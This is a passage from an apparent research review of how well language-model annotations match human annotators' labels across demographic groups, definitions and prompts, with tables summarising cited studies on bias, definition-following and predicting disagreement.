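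Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models from five families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, each with an instruction-tuned counterpart. The study used POPQUORN's two tasks, along with ratings of how intimate tweets are that Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) had assembled for *Beyond Demographics*. In total, it used 43,402 labels from 971 people.

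They read each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings, rather than taking a single label, and compared them with each group's label distribution. Their score is 1 minus a quarter of the earth mover's distance, so it runs from 0 (opposite ends of the scale) to 1 (identical distributions).

Labels from all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned models were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. The average difference in closeness to White and Black annotators was 0.089 (about 0.36 scale points) for base models and 0.047 (about 0.19 points) for instruction-tuned models. The gap for instruction-tuned models is similar to what Schäfer and colleagues found. Gender gaps averaged less than 0.01. Most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest annotators, which fits the age effect in GPT-4o and Claude, while base models were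 generally closest to the oldest.

Having different numbers of annotators in each group could also distort these gaps, so the researchers repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen label per group for each text. Many of the base models' gaps shrank sharply and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank, but every model stayed closer to White annotators than to Black ones. The direction of this racial gap is therefore more reliable than its size.

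Averaged over the three tasks, every model's labels were closest to those of college-educated annotators. This was also true of all 12 instruction-tuned models on politeness, but on offensiveness nine of them were closest to annotators with a high school education or less. Brown and colleagues found the same reversal with different models. Different people rated politeness and offensiveness, so the reversal could come from either the tasks or the annotators.

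The racial pattern was also weaker on offensiveness. Nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closer to White than to Black annotators on that task, compared with all 12 on the other two. On politeness, half of the models were closest to Asian annotators.

The three POPQUORN studies agree about the tilt partly because they used many of the same people's labels. Black annotators gave about 13% of the offensiveness labels, which would be only 30 to 35 people if everyone rated a similar number of comments. If that group happened to be unusual, all three studies would have the same error.

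### Why one dataset gives opposite answers

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, provide a broader test. They combined 219,359 labels from five datasets about offensive language or hate speech, and had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash answer the questions that the human annotators had answered. Like Santy and colleagues, they correlated the models' labels with each group's averages. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

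| Dataset | White annotators | Black annotators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

This was the only racial gap in the same direction in all five datasets. The models were closer to Hispanic than to White annotators in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but not in the other two datasets with Hispanic annotators. The models were closer to women in four datasets and to men in the fifth, and the difference in POPQUORN was too unstable to interpret.

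Panel size probably inflates the two largest gaps in the table. In both datasets, a text typically had six or more labels from White annotators but only about one from a Black annotator. Panel size may not explain the whole gap, because Hispanic annotators in NLPositionality also gave few labels but their correlation was 0.59.

The racial gap was much smaller when Alipour and colleagues compared individual labels across all five datasets. The models matched about 60% of all labels, and the regression implies that a model matching 60% of White annotators' labels would match about 58% of Black annotators' labels.

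However, this doesn't explain why Brown and colleagues found closer agreement with non-White annotators in NLPositionality. Their models and annotators had different instructions. LabintheWild participants saw hate speech defined as abuse that targets a social group, with examples of texts that are rude but not hateful. Brown and colleagues asked the models whether each text was "toxic", without defining the term. A model that answers this broader question correctly will flag some insults that the participants had been told not to count. It will then match whichever group applies the label "hate speech" most broadly, even if it has no particular connection to that group's views.

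The groups in the two studies also differ. In Santy and colleagues' data, White people gave 59% of the hate speech labels that came from people of known ethnicity. Brown and colleagues count 296 White annotators and 766 non-White ones. The non-White group probably includes many people outside the United States who were never asked their ethnicity. If so, the study compares White Americans with a mixture of everyone else, which is weak evidence about Black Americans.

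The education figures have a similar problem. Brown and colleagues report 253 college-educated annotators and 614 others for this dataset, but in Santy and colleagues' version, people with at least a college education gave more than three quarters of the labels. Brown and colleagues' two counts may be swapped.

### Difficult texts and sensitive annotators

Groups can also appear closer to a model for reasons unrelated to their members' shared views. Alipour and colleagues tested three such reasons:

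- **Text difficulty:** a group may have received more of the texts that divide everyone.
- **Annotator sensitivity:** some people rate the same text as more offensive than others do, and they may match a model that also gives high ratings.
- **Agreement within the group:** a model cannot match most members of a group that is itself divided.

All three factors had the expected effects, and difficulty had the largest. The regression implies that a model matching 60% of labels on one text would match about 21% on a text two standard deviations harder, all else equal. Race, gender and the dataset together gave a pseudo-R², a rough measure of how well a regression predicts the outcome, of 0.015. Adding the three factors and the label itself raised it to 0.213.

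This comparison somewhat favours difficulty, sensitivity and agreement over demographics, because the researchers calculated those three measures from the same labels they were trying to match. An annotator's race doesn't depend on the labels. But an annotator who gives an unusual rating automatically has low agreement with their group and is also less likely to match a model that gives the common rating.

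Adding these factors widened the racial gap slightly, from about two percentage points to three. One possible reason is that Black annotators were more sensitive than average, as they were on offensiveness in POPQUORN. This would have raised their agreement with the models and hidden part of the gap.

### How much an annotator's background reveals

A person's demographic background is a very weak predictor of whether a model will match one of their labels. In Schäfer and colleagues' regressions, all the demographic traits together explained 1.2% to 1.6% of the variation in distance between model and human ratings. Adding the particular annotator and text raised this to about 31%. Two people of the same race, age and education can therefore differ a lot in how closely their ratings match a model's, and the match for a single person can vary widely from comment to comment.

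The racial gap looks larger when we average over each annotator's ratings. On offensiveness, GPT-4o's ratings were on average 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', and this distance varied among otherwise similar annotators with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If the distances follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would be further from GPT-4o than an otherwise similar White annotator about 75% of the time. The figure is about 69% for Claude on offensiveness and about 63% for both models on politeness.

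The measured gap also depends on how annotators are grouped. GPT-4o was not clearly further from Asian or Hispanic annotators than from White ones, so combining Asian and Hispanic annotators with Black annotators hides part of the difference. If the groups are weighted by their number of labels in Schäfer and colleagues' sample, the gap of 0.22 points for Black annotators falls to about 0.11 for all non-White annotators. Brown and colleagues used this broader grouping, which may be one reason they found such small differences.

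They conclude that researchers can use model labels without substantially harming how groups are represented. This is reasonable if the aim is to label individual comments, since a gap of a fifth of a scale point rarely changes a label. It is less reassuring if the aim is to measure how offensive Black readers find a forum, because a consistent gap doesn't average out over thousands of comments.

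### What happens when the prompt names a group

An obvious remedy is sociodemographic prompting. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by adding a line such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White" to the prompt and measuring whether the model's ratings moved closer to that group's.

For instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero. Five of the 12 models improved, two barely changed and five got worse. The effect also differed between groups. Naming White people or men moved the models slightly closer to those groups, while naming Black people, Asian people or women moved them further away. The largest change for a single trait was −0.033, for Black annotators. Naming people with a high school education also moved the models closer to that group, while naming those with graduate degrees moved them further away, so the pattern isn't purely one of majority against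 minority.

Naming a demographic group in the prompt lowered scores mainly on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators (about 0.3 scale points) and by 0.035 for both women and Asian annotators. Naming two traits didn't solve the problem, and the prompt "Black woman" had the worst result in the study, at −0.087. On politeness, naming a minority group didn't lower the score.

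The next table compares how each group really differed from the average annotator on offensiveness with how far the instruction-tuned models moved. Both columns are in points on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Group named in the prompt | Group's ratings compared with everyone's | Change in model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |
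| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators and produced a difference for women that hardly existed in the human ratings. For one profane comment about laws on women's bodies, Llama 3.1 70B put most of its probability on ratings of 3 and 4. When the prompt described a woman, it put 84% on a rating of 1. The four women who rated the comment gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5.

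Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompts activate stereotypes. Stereotypes can explain the result for women, but not why the models' ratings ended up further from those of Black annotators after changing in the right direction. The model's original rating also matters. If Black annotators give an average rating of 2.2 and a model already gives 2.5, raising the model's rating by 0.3 moves it further from theirs. Across models and prompts, the more a prompt raised offensiveness ratings, the more it reduced agreement with the named group (a correlation of −0.93).

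The same mechanism works in reverse for politeness. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, by about 0.8 points on average, so nearly any increase in their ratings brought them closer to every group. Only five of the 11 prompts that named a race, a gender or both moved the ratings in the direction that the named group differed from the average. Naming a group can therefore improve the score by correcting a general error, even if the model has captured nothing about that group.

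Schäfer and colleagues compared prompts containing demographic details with prompts containing irrelevant ones, such as a height, a star sign or a house number. The demographic details changed GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by an average of 0.19 points, and the irrelevant ones by about 0.24. For Claude, the figures were 0.16 and 0.21. The researchers consider the demographic changes more systematic because they varied with the group named, while the particular star sign or house number made little difference. But these averages ignore the direction of the changes, much of which may just reflect sensitivity to extra words in the prompt.

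Larger models didn't respond to group names more accurately. A second prompt format, in which the model stated the identity itself in a short interview, made the effect negative for all 16 groups in the instruction-tuned models.

By contrast, ten of the 11 base models improved overall in the first format, and on average naming a group moved them closer to that group, whichever one it was. But their average gain was only 0.014, and without a group name they were 0.077 behind the instruction-tuned models. A researcher who switched to a base model because it responds more evenly across groups would usually get labels further from people's overall.

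## Why do models read texts differently?

Telling a model to answer as a member of a group rarely moved its labels closer to that group's, and giving it definitions and examples often changes its labels less than researchers hope. The leading explanation is that training gives a model its own concept of "toxic" or "angry", which instructions shift only partly. A model's concept here means the pattern in its labels when the prompt names a quality without defining it. There is good evidence that models have such default concepts, but it is less clear how much instructions can change them, because the main experiments count every departure from a gold label as an error.

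### How often a better prompt corrects an error

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) provide the most detailed test in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. Their plain-language account, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example "you are awful at this". In an online game, this could count as toxic because it insults another player, but it isn't hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group, so a model with one fixed idea of toxicity can't match both standards.

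The study used five datasets with different definitions of the quality being labelled. Two contained social media posts, and the other three contained gaming chat, Fox News comments and forum comments respectively. Nine models labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset. The first prompt only named the quality, such as "toxic". Later prompts added the dataset's definition, four labelled examples, both, or a definition of a related concept from another source.

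The researchers then calculated a rescue rate:

rescue rate = initial errors that a later prompt corrects / all initial errors

If a model mislabels 200 texts and a new prompt corrects 70 of them, the rescue rate is 35%. The overall rate was 34.8%. Rates for individual models ranged from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B, and larger models did not consistently do better. The rescue rate was 51.8% for errors where the model's stated confidence was 60% to 70%, but only 20.8% where it was above 90%. Casanova and colleagues call this resistance to correction "decision stickiness".

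The 34.8% is an average over prompts, so the share of errors that at least one prompt could correct must be higher. The published counts imply eight prompts per error, five of them with a wrong definition, but the wrong definitions don't seem to have lowered the average much. The right definition changed 11.3% of labels and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%, which implies that it corrected about 33% of the errors and made about 6% of the correct labels wrong. Errors were therefore more than five times as likely to change as correct labels, but accuracy rose by less than two points (2.2 for the six models in the main regressions) because there were about four times as many correct labels as errors.

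Poor prompt design probably isn't the main reason for the small gain. Software that searched for the most helpful examples reached 80.2%, or 81.5% with the definition added.

Repeated correction within one conversation worked even less well. For six of the models, the researchers added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, and showed the model its previous answers each time. The three steps corrected 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of errors made with more than 90% confidence. A single fresh prompt corrected a larger share, so showing the models their earlier answers may have made them less likely to change those answers.

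### Does a familiar definition make a model more accurate?

Casanova and colleagues also measured how close each model's concept was to each dataset's definition. They call this definition-specific familiarity. First, they asked the model to describe in its own words what counts as, for example, toxic. Then a sentence encoder, a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converted the description and the dataset's definition into two lists, *u* and *v*. Their cosine similarity is:

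similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The familiarity score is the average similarity across six encoders.

The researchers measured memorisation by giving the model the first 40% of a text and comparing its continuation with the real one. They used three comparisons, ranging from matching words to matching overall meaning.

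Familiarity correlated with accuracy at 0.41 across 54 model-dataset pairs, after controlling for differences between datasets. The three memorisation measures correlated with accuracy at −0.15 to −0.19, so there was no sign that models did better because they had seen the texts before. In a smaller test on irony and subjectivity, the correlation between familiarity and accuracy was 0.34.

A correlation of 0.41 explains about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Some of that could reflect general ability, since a more capable model may both write a better definition and label texts more accurately. The correlation fell to 0.25 when the prompt included the right definition, which fits the idea that a definition helps models whose own concept differs more from it. But it rose to 0.62 when the prompt included labelled examples instead, although examples should also help a model with an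 unfamiliar concept. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that familiarity causes accuracy.

### What happened when the definition was wrong

Models did respond to wrong definitions. The next table shows this for all nine models, except that the accuracy column covers only six. That column compares each prompt with the prompt that had no definition, on the same datasets, and comes from rounding the published averages:

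| Definition in the prompt | Labels changed | Bias in the share labelled positive | Accuracy compared with no definition | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 11.3% | Reference | +2 points | 88.1% |
| Hate speech on Twitter (narrow) | 23.1% | −12.1 points | +1 | 88.1% |
| Hate speech in Fox News comments (narrow) | 17.5% | −7.2 | 0 | 90.6% |
| Toxicity in GameTox (medium) | 15.4% | +0.5 | +3 | 86.5% |
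| Offensive language in OLID (medium) | 10.9% | +5.1 | +1 | 89.1% |
| General toxicity (broad) | 9.2% | +8.8 | 0 | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity (broad) | 13.3% | +13.1 | −3 | 88.5% |

Models labelled fewer texts as positive with the narrow definitions and more with the broad ones. The narrow definitions require an attack on someone's identity, such as their race or religion. The choice of definition could change accuracy a lot on a particular dataset. On Fox News comments, accuracy was 61.6% with the gaming definition and 78.4% with the Twitter one.

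Casanova and colleagues tested the Fox News definition only on the other four datasets, where it did about as well as no definition. Its average was slightly higher than that of the right definitions (82.6% compared with 82.0%), but only the right definitions' average includes the Fox News comments, which were harder than average. Five of the six wrong definitions did about as well as no definition or better, so some of the two-point gain from the right definition may come from having any detailed definition.

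The models' stated confidence barely changed, averaging 87.0% with no definition and 85% to 91% with a wrong one, so researchers can't use it to detect an unsuitable definition. This isn't necessarily a fault in the models, since an insult can clearly meet a broad definition even if the researcher should have chosen a narrower one.

### Some stubborn errors may be defensible

An "error" in this study is any label that differs from the gold label. Suppose a model's label differs from the gold label on 20 of 100 texts, but most careful readers applying the definition would agree with the model on 8 of them. A prompt that corrected half of the 12 real errors would have a rescue rate of only 30%, and one that corrected all 12 would reach 60%.

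Unreliable gold labels could account for a good part of the persistent disagreement between models and annotators. For more than a quarter of the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, changing one annotator's vote would have flipped the gold label. When a model confidently disagrees with a label, either the model or the label could be wrong.

The researchers repeated the rescue test on a dataset designed to reduce bias in labels for comments about identity groups and found similar rates, from 24.9% to 38.2%. This known bias is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results on the forum labels, but the test doesn't rule out ordinary disagreement. A better check would be to have new annotators relabel the persistent errors using the same definition. Most of the nine models date from 2024, so current models may be easier to correct.

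### Emotion labels and the pull of prior knowledge

In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar resistance in emotion recognition. They tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on tweets and Reddit comments.

To estimate a model's default labels, researchers gave it example texts with labels drawn at random from the dataset. These examples show the format and the available emotions, but not which texts should get which emotion. The researchers then gave the model examples with the correct ("gold") labels and compared its new labels with both the gold labels and its default labels. The "pull" of prior knowledge is how much closer the new labels are to the default labels than to the gold labels.

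The larger models' answers stayed closer to their defaults. GPT-3.5 did almost no better when the examples had correct labels than when they had random ones, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 stayed closer to its defaults than the 13-billion one. When the examples carried GPT-3.5's own default labels, its answers matched those labels almost twice as well as they had matched the gold labels. GPT-3.5 could therefore reproduce a consistent way of labelling emotions, as long as that way was close to its own default.

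Gold labels contain some noise that no model can predict, while two sets of answers from one model share the same tendencies. We would therefore expect some pull toward a model's defaults even if it learned well from examples. But noise can't explain all of the pull, because a much smaller model trained on the datasets matched the gold labels far better, by more than 50% on GoEmotions. The estimated defaults varied between runs, so they only roughly measure what the model would do without examples.

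Majority voting may also be a cause. One annotator's view may prevail in the first example and another's in the second, so the examples look inconsistent and the model falls back on its default. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues tested this in a follow-up paper, *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024), with six models on emotions and moral judgements. They kept the example texts in the same order and changed only the labels, using either the majority vote or one annotator's labels.

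Models generally matched individual annotators better than they matched the majority. When the researchers ranked the majority labels alongside those of individual annotators by how well models reproduced them, the majority labels averaged the 22nd percentile. One annotator tended to choose "authority" whenever a text mentioned an authority figure. After models received examples from this annotator, their scores on that label rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, which suggests that models can pick up a clear and consistent standard. But the label was also more frequent in this annotator's examples, which alone could have raised the scores.

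Majority voting explains only part of the problem, because the models still did much worse than a small model trained on majority labels. The evidence is also fairly weak, since each test set had only 71 to 100 texts and Chochlakis and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

### Label names can outweigh definitions

Swapping definitions between labels is a more direct way to find out what a model relies on. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues did this for three political datasets in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026). For instance, the label "rally" might be given the definition of a march. A model that follows the definition would then label marches "rally", while one that relies on the word's usual meaning would still label them "march".

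| Dataset | Mistral 7B: followed the new definition | Mistral 7B: kept the original label | Llama 3.3 70B: followed the new definition | Llama 3.3 70B: kept the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 25% | 45% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 0% | 50% |

The remaining answers matched neither. The Llama figures come from 200 texts per dataset and a single rearrangement, so they are less precise. Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models on the human labels, which made both keep the original labels more often on all three datasets. Fine-tuning raised accuracy but did not reliably make the models follow the definitions in the prompt.

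This experiment shows that a label's usual meaning has a strong influence, but the instructions were deliberately strange. A person who saw "rally" defined as a march might assume someone had mixed up the codebook. The toxicity experiment used plausible definitions for the label, and models changed their labels more readily in the intended direction.

Hate speech labels show a similar mixture. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) shuffled the definitions of "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". They scored models by the correlation between predicted and gold labels, where guessing scores 0. GPT-4's score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. If it had fully followed the shuffled definitions, its average score would have been below zero, so it must have relied largely on the labels' usual meanings. Llama 3's score fell only from 0.21 to 0.17.

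Well-chosen examples can overcome this default. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral 7B 8 to 20 labelled texts similar to the one it had to label. When they swapped all the definitions but kept the examples' original labels, the model's F1 against the new definitions was about 0.02. When they relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70.

This need not contradict the emotion studies, in which correct examples hardly helped, because those studies mostly used randomly chosen examples. Random examples lowered F1 in Mishra and colleagues' study too. Examples that resemble the text being labelled can supply the answer more directly, through their own labels. On two of the datasets, copying the most common label among the retrieved texts, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement from adding those texts as examples. The examples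 may therefore have changed Mistral's labels without teaching it the new definitions.

### Which stage of training creates the defaults?

Models presumably learn from pretraining text how people use words such as "toxic". This could plausibly explain why they label texts differently from annotators, but it is unproven because none of these studies varied the pretraining text. Casanova and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models and acknowledge that they can't tell which stage of training produced the defaults.

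There is better evidence that later training makes models less flexible. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks, such as predicting a person's opinions from their earlier answers, required a model to adjust its answers to examples in the prompt. Instruction-tuned versions were less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. On ordinary tests of ability they were worse in two of 24 comparisons, so they hadn't lost the general ability to use examples.

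The tuned versions also gave a narrower range of answers. For Gemma and Qwen, the tuned version gave the actual answer a lower probability in all 50 comparisons on tasks with a fixed set of answers. However, instruction-tuned models were closer than base models to POPQUORN's annotators, so tuning doesn't necessarily move labels further from people's overall.

This experiment compares versions of the same model, so it isolates the combined effect of everything developers do after pretraining, but it can't separate instruction tuning from safety training. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, only as hypotheses, that tuning may create strong defaults, that models may be trained too much on tasks with one correct answer, and that they may overfit to particular benchmarks.

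Safety training could make models more likely to flag insults, which would fit their overuse of the "hate speech" label on English posts. Casanova and colleagues also note that developers may deliberately limit how far a prompt can change a model's behaviour. Testing either idea would require versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

Missing context is a simpler explanation for some errors. In the toxicity study, prompts also rarely corrected errors with very low confidence. The texts involved had a median length of 6 words, compared with 22 for the rest, and many were fragments of gaming chat such as "noob" or "bot". Casanova and colleagues argue that whether these texts are toxic depends on a conversation the model never received. They didn't test this by adding the conversation, so the evidence is a correlation between short texts and errors that prompts rarely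 corrected.

Experiments have isolated the effects of three of these possible causes: label–definition pairings, example labels and post-training as a whole. The separate effects of pretraining text, safety training and missing context are still conjecture.

### Why a fuller codebook helped more than a definition

The right definition added only about two points of accuracy in the toxicity study, whereas the revised Cold War codebook raised the coders' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64. The codebook's gain is still larger when measured as percentage agreement. The coders agreed on 64% of text pairings under the old codebook, and an alpha of 0.64 implies about 82% under the new one if the two labels are equally common.

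One reason is that the original instructions were incomplete. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by incomplete definitions from errors in applying definitions. The old Cold War codebook gave too little guidance on texts that covered both an adversary's politics and military matters. No reader could work out the intended rule from the label alone, so writing it down helped both people and most recent models. By contrast, a short definition of "toxic" mostly repeats what a model already associates with that familiar word.

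Results from other specialised tasks support this explanation. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on identifying what one political actor did to another. Average F1 rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with clearer definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise found that definitions helped more in specialised tasks than in general ones. But models with higher scores can still apply a codebook inconsistently. In He and colleagues' study, simply reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2% of labels on a subset of 312 texts.

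For hate speech, the effect of a definition also depends on the model. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) compared definitions with different levels of detail on three datasets and found no consistent effect across three models.

The Cold War and toxicity studies also measured success differently. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the coders relabelled the texts with the new codebook, so the human labels changed along with the instructions. The toxicity study kept its gold labels fixed, so a model that followed the written definition more closely could gain little accuracy, or even lose some, if the original annotators had relied partly on their own views.

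## Can a model predict how people will judge a text if it is asked to?

A model might label texts differently from people and still predict people's labels well when asked to. Recent models are fairly good at estimating what share of a large group would call a comment toxic, but they are much worse at predicting which texts people will disagree about and how a particular person will label a text.

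Suppose 70 of 100 women call a comment toxic and 30 don't. A researcher could ask a model to predict any of the following:

- **The spread of labels** is how evenly people divide. A common measure is *p*(1 − *p*), half the Gini impurity, where *p* is the share who say "toxic". It is 0.21 here.
- **The group's average** is the 70% itself.
- **One person's label** is whether a particular woman is among the 70 or the 30.

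With only two labels, anyone who knew the exact average could work out the spread. A rough estimate of the average is less useful for this. If the true figure is 70%, estimates of 50% and 90% are both 20 points out, but the first implies that women are evenly divided and the second that nearly all of them agree.

### Which texts divide people?

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict the spread of human labels. It uses five sets of yes-or-no labels covering hate speech in social media posts, preferences between chatbot answers, and positive, negative or ambiguous emotion in Reddit comments. The prompts include the original annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree.

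The study compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, in five matched sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers typically train them on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. The chat models either answered immediately or followed a prompt to reason step by step first (chain-of-thought prompting). The study tested these three approaches at each size, with and without examples and with two ways of getting a distribution, for a total of 60 set-ups.

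In 95% of matched comparisons, asking a model for a percentage gave a higher correlation between the predicted and actual spread than sampling ten answers and counting them. This fits the earlier evidence that repeated runs of a model are not a sample of people. But even with percentages and no examples, the average correlation on randomly chosen texts was only about 0.1 for ambiguous emotion and 0.37 for hate speech. Inoshita and colleagues found correlations of about 0.2 on emotions without asking for a prediction. DeBERTa, a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of human-labelled texts, beat every prompted model on four of the five datasets, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.55.

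The researchers also built a set of 200 contested texts for each dataset. On each text, at least two annotators had disagreed with the majority, and the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, in percentage points, for prompts without examples:

| | Chatbot preference | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
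|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, immediate answer | 27 | 23 | 29 | 28 | 22 |
| Chat models, step by step | 20 | 21 | 24 | 22 | 19 |
| Reasoning models | 24 | 22 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on human labels | 9 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

These gaps are large. The true shares all lie between 33% and 67%, so answering "50%" every time would never be off by more than 17 points. That strategy would fail on ordinary texts, but the comparison suggests that the prompted models often didn't detect that these texts were contested.

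The test is somewhat harsh, because small panels can make a fairly clear text look contested. If 80% of a population would call a post hateful, five random annotators will split three to two, in one direction or the other, about a quarter of the time. A model that correctly predicted 80% would then differ from the panel by 20 or 40 percentage points.

### Does reasoning help or hurt?

Ni and colleagues conclude that the way reasoning models reason makes them worse at predicting disagreement. These models were closer to the human shares than matching chat models in only 18% of comparisons on contested texts, but in 62% on random texts. Both results would follow if reasoning models gave more lopsided percentages, which would be more accurate for the many texts that people agree on and less accurate for the few that they don't.

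Whether the reasoning models do worse also depends on what they are compared with. Without examples in the prompt, they did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, but on four of the five datasets they did better than chat models that answered immediately. With five examples, they did worse than both on four of the five datasets.

Step-by-step prompting brought chat models closer to the human shares in 70% of comparisons on contested texts, so reasoning in itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The researchers read the reasoning for 40 texts on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1 concentrated on the guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people with different backgrounds.

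Training on problems with one right answer could explain this, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The smaller reasoning models learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, so they differ from their chat counterparts in more than one way.

In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to report human disagreement. For each text, the model gives a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The confidence should equal the share of people who would choose that label.

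The first stage is fine-tuning on human labels and on reasons that GPT-4o drafted. Texts that people agree on count for more when the model learns which label to give, and contested texts count for more when it learns to explain why people might differ. The second stage rewards good reasons and accurate confidence. The reward for confidence is:

reward = 1 − |share implied by the model − actual share of people|

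Suppose 60% of annotators call a tweet offensive. A model that answers "offensive" scores 0.7 if its confidence is 0.9 and 1, the maximum, if its confidence is 0.6. If it answers "not offensive" with a confidence of 0.6, it scores 0.8, because that answer implies that 40% of annotators would call the tweet offensive. A model that gives the majority's answer too confidently can therefore score lower than one that gives the opposite answer with less confidence.

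Lu and colleagues report that, on sarcasm, emotion and offensiveness, this training preserved accuracy on the majority label and brought the model's confidence closer to the split among human annotators, including on borderline texts. It also helped on data unlike the training data. However, each training text had only three to six human labels, so the targets for the model's confidence were rough.

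### Estimating a group's average

Models do best at estimating averages. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), Amin, Tian and colleagues argue that a person and a model are doing the same task when they estimate what share of women would call a comment toxic. Neither can observe the answer, so whichever has the smaller error is the better estimator.

They divide that error into parts. Each estimate equals the true share, plus a bias μ that is typical of that kind of estimator, plus a leftover error that averages zero and has variance *V*. Averaging *k* estimates leaves the bias unchanged, because all the estimates share it. The leftover errors partly cancel out, but less so if they are correlated. If any two of them have a correlation of γ, the variance of the average is:

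[*kV* + *k*(*k* − 1)γ*V*] / *k*² = γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V*/*k*

Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error:

error = μ² + γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V*/*k*

Only the last term shrinks as the number of estimates grows. The middle term, a correlation floor, remains because people from the same culture (or runs of similar models) tend to make the same mistakes.

The same formula covers women who simply give their own labels. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, a randomly chosen woman's label is 100% or 0% as an estimate of that share. It has no bias, but its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose a model's answers average 90%, which is 20 points too high, with a standard deviation of 5 points:

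| Estimate of the 70% | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One woman's label | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 46 points |
| One model answer | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 | 21 points |
| Average of ten women's labels | 0 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 14 points |

The model is much more accurate than one woman's label, about as accurate as five women's labels combined, and less accurate than ten combined. Running the model ten times would hardly improve its accuracy, because the squared bias of 0.04 would remain.

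### How well models did

Amin and colleagues tested this with 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people said whether they themselves found each comment toxic, and the researchers treated the share who did as the true answer. Other people and a range of models then estimated these shares without seeing the labels.

For all three groups, a single estimate from each of three GPT models was more accurate than a single person's estimate. People tended to underestimate how many members of the group would call a comment toxic. The models had less bias, sometimes in the opposite direction, and much less variance. For women's ratings, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

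That is useful when a project can afford only three labels per text, but it isn't very precise. If women split 70/30 on a text, the average of four labels is typically off by about 23 percentage points.

The choice of model family and size could also reverse the comparison with people, and bigger models weren't always better. Mixing models from different families reduced the error modestly, but the mixture was often still worse than the best single model. Raising the temperature did little. For the open-weight GPT models, adding definitions of toxicity to the prompt generally reduced the error, while adding three examples made GPT-5.1 worse.

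Post-training seems to reduce variance but increase bias. For women's ratings, the base version of Gemma 3 12B had an average bias of about 1 point and a variance of 0.033, while the instruction-tuned version had an average bias of about 10 points and a variance of 0.001. Tuned models still had lower error for a single estimate, but their bias would matter more if a researcher averaged many answers.

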